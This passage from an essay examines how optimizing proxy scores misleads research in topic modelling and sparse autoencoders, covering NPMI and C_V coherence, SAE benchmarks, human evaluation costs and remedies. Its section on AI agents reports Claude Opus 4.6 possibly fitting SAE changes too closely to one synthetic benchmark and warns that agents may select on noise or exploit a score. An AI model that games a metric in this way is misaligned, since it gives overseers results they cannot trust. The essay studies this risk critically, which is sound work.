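The outcome is worse if the relationship weakens among the best candidates. The table compares three cases. In all of them, expected quality rises by 0.4 per unit of score up to a score of 1.5. Above that, it keeps rising, stays flat or falls at the same rate:

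| Candidates | Winner's score | Quality if it keeps rising | Quality if it stays flat | Quality if it falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

In the last column, a longer search produces a worse result, and eventually one below average. The developer would get little warning, because only about 7% of candidates score above 1.5 and the correlation across all candidates would still be about 0.35.

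It is unclear how often this happens with SAEs. Wang and colleagues found a link between interpretation scores and steering that disappeared among the latents that steered best, but that comparison was not like for like. A clearer result is that the rank correlation between the two was 0.30 across all SAEs but averaged only 0.17 among SAEs with the same sparsity, with a confidence interval that included zero. Most papers compare SAEs at a fixed sparsity, where a developer who chose the SAE with the higher interpretation score would therefore pick the better one for steering in only about 58% of pairs.

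### Forty papers and no human judges

Topic modelling has a longer history of optimizing a score. From the papers cited in a survey of neural topic models, Hoyle and colleagues selected the forty that proposed a model, mentioned interpretability and compared the model's topics with those of an earlier one. All forty claimed better coherence, but none included a systematic human evaluation of it.

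Most of the papers (26) used NPMI. Only ten clearly stated which text the word counts came from, although that choice affects how well the score matches human judgement. Several counted words as occurring together if they appeared anywhere in the same document, a version of NPMI that nobody had compared with human ratings.

Only five of the forty papers tuned all the models they compared. Tuning selects the best of several results, so tuning one model more than another can produce a winner by itself. If a team tries 100 settings of its own model and one of an older model, its own model will lead by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, even if the two are equally good. Only eleven papers ran their models several times or tested for statistical significance.

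The new models also scored outside the range in which researchers had tested NPMI. One of the best topics from latent Dirichlet allocation, "station, line, bridge, railway, trains", had an NPMI of 0.27. One of the best from the neural Dirichlet-VAE, "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae", had 0.46. Both make sense, and the mushroom topic doesn't seem much more coherent than the railway one. At this level, a higher NPMI may mostly indicate rarer words.

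### Topic models trained on coherence

Some researchers went further and made coherence part of the training objective. Ding, Nallapati and Xiang (2018), in *Coherence-Aware Neural Topic Modeling*, described their model as the first of this kind. They couldn't train on NPMI directly, because it depends on looking up word counts in a large body of text, which gives the training process no direction in which to adjust the model. Instead they used a surrogate based on word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. A topic scores well on the surrogate if its words' embeddings lie close together. Training then maximizes

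usual objective + λ × (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_K)

where C is the surrogate score of each of the K topics and λ sets how much coherence counts.

On a collection of newsgroup posts, with 50 topics, training on coherence raised NPMI from 0.18 to 0.28 and left perplexity about the same (780 before, 775 after). ProdLDA, an existing model, reached the same NPMI without training on coherence, but its perplexity was much worse, at 1,172. So the new model was an improvement by both automated measures.

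On New York Times articles, by contrast, the surrogate rose clearly during training but NPMI hardly moved. Ding and colleagues suspected that the cause was the many names in that collection, which made up about 58,000 of its 140,000 distinct words.

The two scores diverged once a model was trained on one of them, though little beforehand suggested they would. Ding and colleagues had checked both against people's ratings of older topics, and on New York Times topics the correlations were nearly identical, at 0.73 for the surrogate and 0.72 for NPMI. Nobody rated the new topics, so we don't know which score would have matched people's ratings better.

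Gui, Leng and colleagues (2019) used C_V as a reward in *Neural Topic Model with Reinforcement Learning*. Their program repeatedly chose which words the topic model could use, favouring words that had contributed to high-scoring topics. They then compared the finished model with others by the same score.

With 30 topics on the newsgroup posts, their model scored 0.577 and the best existing model scored 0.537. When they gave the existing model the vocabulary their program had chosen, its score rose to 0.560. So more than half of the lead came from the choice of vocabulary.

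Gui and colleagues also ran a test that was not part of the reward, in which a classifier sorted the posts by newsgroup using only their topics. The classifier was 48% accurate with the new model and 41% accurate with latent Dirichlet allocation. This suggests that the topics did improve in some respect, though the advantage nearly vanished when the classifier could also use the posts' words.

They didn't ask people to rate the topics, and they printed only three examples from the trained model. One was "drives, friend, sports, espn, michigan", which looks like a mixture of computer hardware and sport. Lim and Lauw later showed that C_V can give high scores to unrelated words, so it was a risky reward. One example isn't enough to tell whether the model had exploited that defect.

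Another weakness of coherence as a target is that it scores each topic separately, so a model could get an excellent average by repeating its best topic fifty times. Gui and colleagues subtracted a penalty for overlap between topics, and Hoyle and colleagues discarded models with very repetitive topics before selecting by NPMI. *Diversity-Aware Coherence Loss for Improving Neural Topic Models* (2023) still trains on coherence but adds a term for diversity. These corrections are sensible, but they only prevent failures that someone has already noticed.

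### SAE designs and interpretation scores

When Karvonen and colleagues announced SAEBench in December 2024, they listed nine recent SAE designs, including Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. They observed that most work on improving SAEs measured only whether reconstruction improved at a given sparsity. They also acknowledged that this proxy had some value, since training for sparsity had produced interpretable latents.

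Choosing designs by their reconstruction scores can favour the wrong one. For example, it would have picked matching-pursuit SAEs, whose latents were harder to interpret and matched known features poorly.

Researchers rarely seem to train an SAE directly on an interpretation score, probably because a language model has to write and test a description of each latent, which is slow and gives no gradient. The closest example is a model trained to write neuron descriptions with high simulation scores. Puri and colleagues found that its best-scoring descriptions were hardly better by other measures.

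A benchmark can also be fitted to another benchmark. *CE-Bench* (2025) adds two scores for an SAE's latents and subtracts a penalty, α × sparsity. It sets α by searching for the value that best matches existing results, and it treats SAEBench as the ground truth. The two benchmarks therefore agree partly by design, and *CE-Bench* may inherit SAEBench's mistakes.

### AI agents that improve SAEs

AI agents can now run the whole cycle of changing an SAE, training it and checking its score. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench. Training an SAE on this benchmark takes about 20 minutes, so Claude could test many ideas. It raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, and to 0.97 within another day with occasional suggestions from Chanin. The final F1 matched that of ordinary probes trained on labelled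 data. MCC, which measures how well latents match true feature directions, rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

The most original change came from a 2010 paper that Claude had found by itself. The SAE first estimates which latents are active, then uses the reconstruction error to correct that estimate. Repeating the correction more than about three times, or letting the SAE learn more of the procedure's settings, increased explained variance but made the SAE track the true features less well. If Claude had been optimizing for explained variance, it would probably have continued with these changes.

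F1 on this benchmark compares latents with known features, so it measures quality directly on the synthetic data. It becomes a proxy when the goal is a better SAE for language models. Chanin suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to this one synthetic model. The correction procedure seemed to break on language models at its original setting, and at gentler settings Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise.

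One commenter warned that many such gains are probably noise, because agents can try far more ideas than people can. The commenter cited an automated project to improve language model training whose last "improvement" was a different random seed. Chanin agreed that much of this work would optimize for noise, but thought it worthwhile if even a tenth of it led to something insightful.

Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, gave agents a reconstruction target instead. The agents had to improve SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B-it, at two levels of sparsity. For each language model, the program averaged

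ln(error of the best standard SAE / error of the new SAE)

and used the lower of the two averages as the score. Halving the error in every case would score 0.69. A new SAE also had to stay close to the target sparsity, use at least 5% of its latents and nearly match the standard SAEs on loss recovered. These conditions rule out some cheap ways of raising the score, but none of them concerns what the latents mean.

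The SAE that Lange and colleagues highlight reduced reconstruction error by 28.8% to 53.8%, although it took about 40 times as long to train. This improvement is unlikely to be the result of selection on noise, because the final test used new data and retrained every SAE from scratch with two seeds. But the SAE did worse on targeted probe perturbation (TPP), and Lange and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction doesn't establish that the SAE is more interpretable. In their instructions, they had left out automated interpretation, RAVEL and absorption, and had told the agents not to claim that the latents were interpretable.

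The drop in TPP is weak evidence of harm, since Chanin found that test unreliable enough to advise against using it. The SAE's design gives more reason for concern. The SAE chooses latents in two rounds, with the second fitting what the first left over, and then refines their strengths in four more steps. This resembles both matching pursuit and the repeated corrections that explained more variance in Claude's experiments but tracked features less well. Training the same SAE on SynthSAEBench would show how many features it recovers.

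### Documented harm and possible harm

The best-documented harm so far is that researchers have judged the wrong models to be better. Dozens of papers claimed more coherent topics based on their models' scores, but Hoyle and colleagues found that the model with the better score was often not the one people judged better. This probably wasted a good deal of work, and may have led some analysts to adopt a newer model when latent Dirichlet allocation would have served them as well or better.

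There is less evidence that optimization made the models themselves worse. People still rated the topics of the NPMI-tuned models fairly highly, and newer SAE designs were no worse at probing than older ones. Matching pursuit is the clearest case where optimization did seem to make a model worse, but most researchers have not adopted that design.

Stronger optimization is the larger risk. A person might compare ten variants of an SAE, while a group of agents could compare thousands and combine the changes that raise the score. If the relationship between score and quality does weaken or reverse at high scores, agents will reach that point sooner. Neither of the agent projects has demonstrated this on a language model.

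### What the remedies cost

Repeating each measurement with several random seeds reduces selection on noise. If the mismatch between score and quality were entirely random, averaging five measurements would raise a correlation of 0.4 to about 0.7, and choosing the highest-scoring of 100 candidates would gain 1.75 standard deviations in quality instead of 1.0. But repetition doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as NPMI's preference for jargon. Extra seeds are also expensive for SAEs. Chanin estimates that properly testing one design change on SAEBench can easily cost $1,000 or more.

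Using several scores makes it harder to improve one while making everything else worse, and it takes little extra work if the software already exists. However, the results often conflict, and a developer can then emphasize whichever score went up. If a change has no effect and eight independent scores each have a 5% chance of showing a significant difference, at least one will do so about a third of the time. A developer should therefore name the main score in advance.

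Random baselines take about as much compute as training one or two more SAEs. They can show that a test is too easy, but they don't help much in choosing between two good SAEs, since both will beat the baseline.

A held-out test is one that developers don't use while they are making changes. Testing on new data can show that a design scored well by chance, but if the final score is still reconstruction error, it can't show that reconstruction error is a poor target. For that, the final test has to measure something else, such as interpretability or the recovery of known features. A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who see its results will start to choose designs that do well on it.

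Human judges are cheaper than a reader of the forty papers might expect. Hoyle and colleagues paid $2.50 for a survey with ratings and $3 for one with word intrusion, and each survey covered 40 topics. Having fifteen people judge 150 topics in both tasks would cost about $310 before the recruitment platform's fees, which a team could easily afford for the final comparison of three models. Judging all 164 settings that Hoyle and colleagues tried for each model would have cost about $50,000, so an automated score is still needed to narrow down the candidates.

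Crowdworkers are themselves a proxy for the specialists who use topic models. Hoyle and colleagues argue for starting from what those users need, since there is no generic document collection or analyst. A trial with real users comes closest to measuring what matters, but it takes the most time and its results may apply only to one subject. It is best used to check occasionally whether improvements in the quicker scores still reflect improvements for users.

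### The case for having a target

One could reply that a field without a target can't measure its progress. Developers make many small changes and need a quick way to tell which to keep. In the example with 100 candidates, choosing the one with the highest score gained a full standard deviation in quality, even though the score's correlation with quality was only 0.4. Picking a candidate at random would have gained nothing. Perplexity and reconstruction error have also revealed plainly bad models.

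Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench partly because they found existing benchmarks too noisy to detect improvements. They describe it as a lower-bound test. Its data are known to be sparse combinations of feature directions, so an SAE design that fails there is unlikely to find a real network's features. Claude's experiments suggest that success there is much less informative.

This reply seems right, but it only justifies using an imperfect score to discard weak candidates and decide what to test next. Declaring a winner requires more evidence than that score, particularly when a few hundred dollars would pay for people to check.
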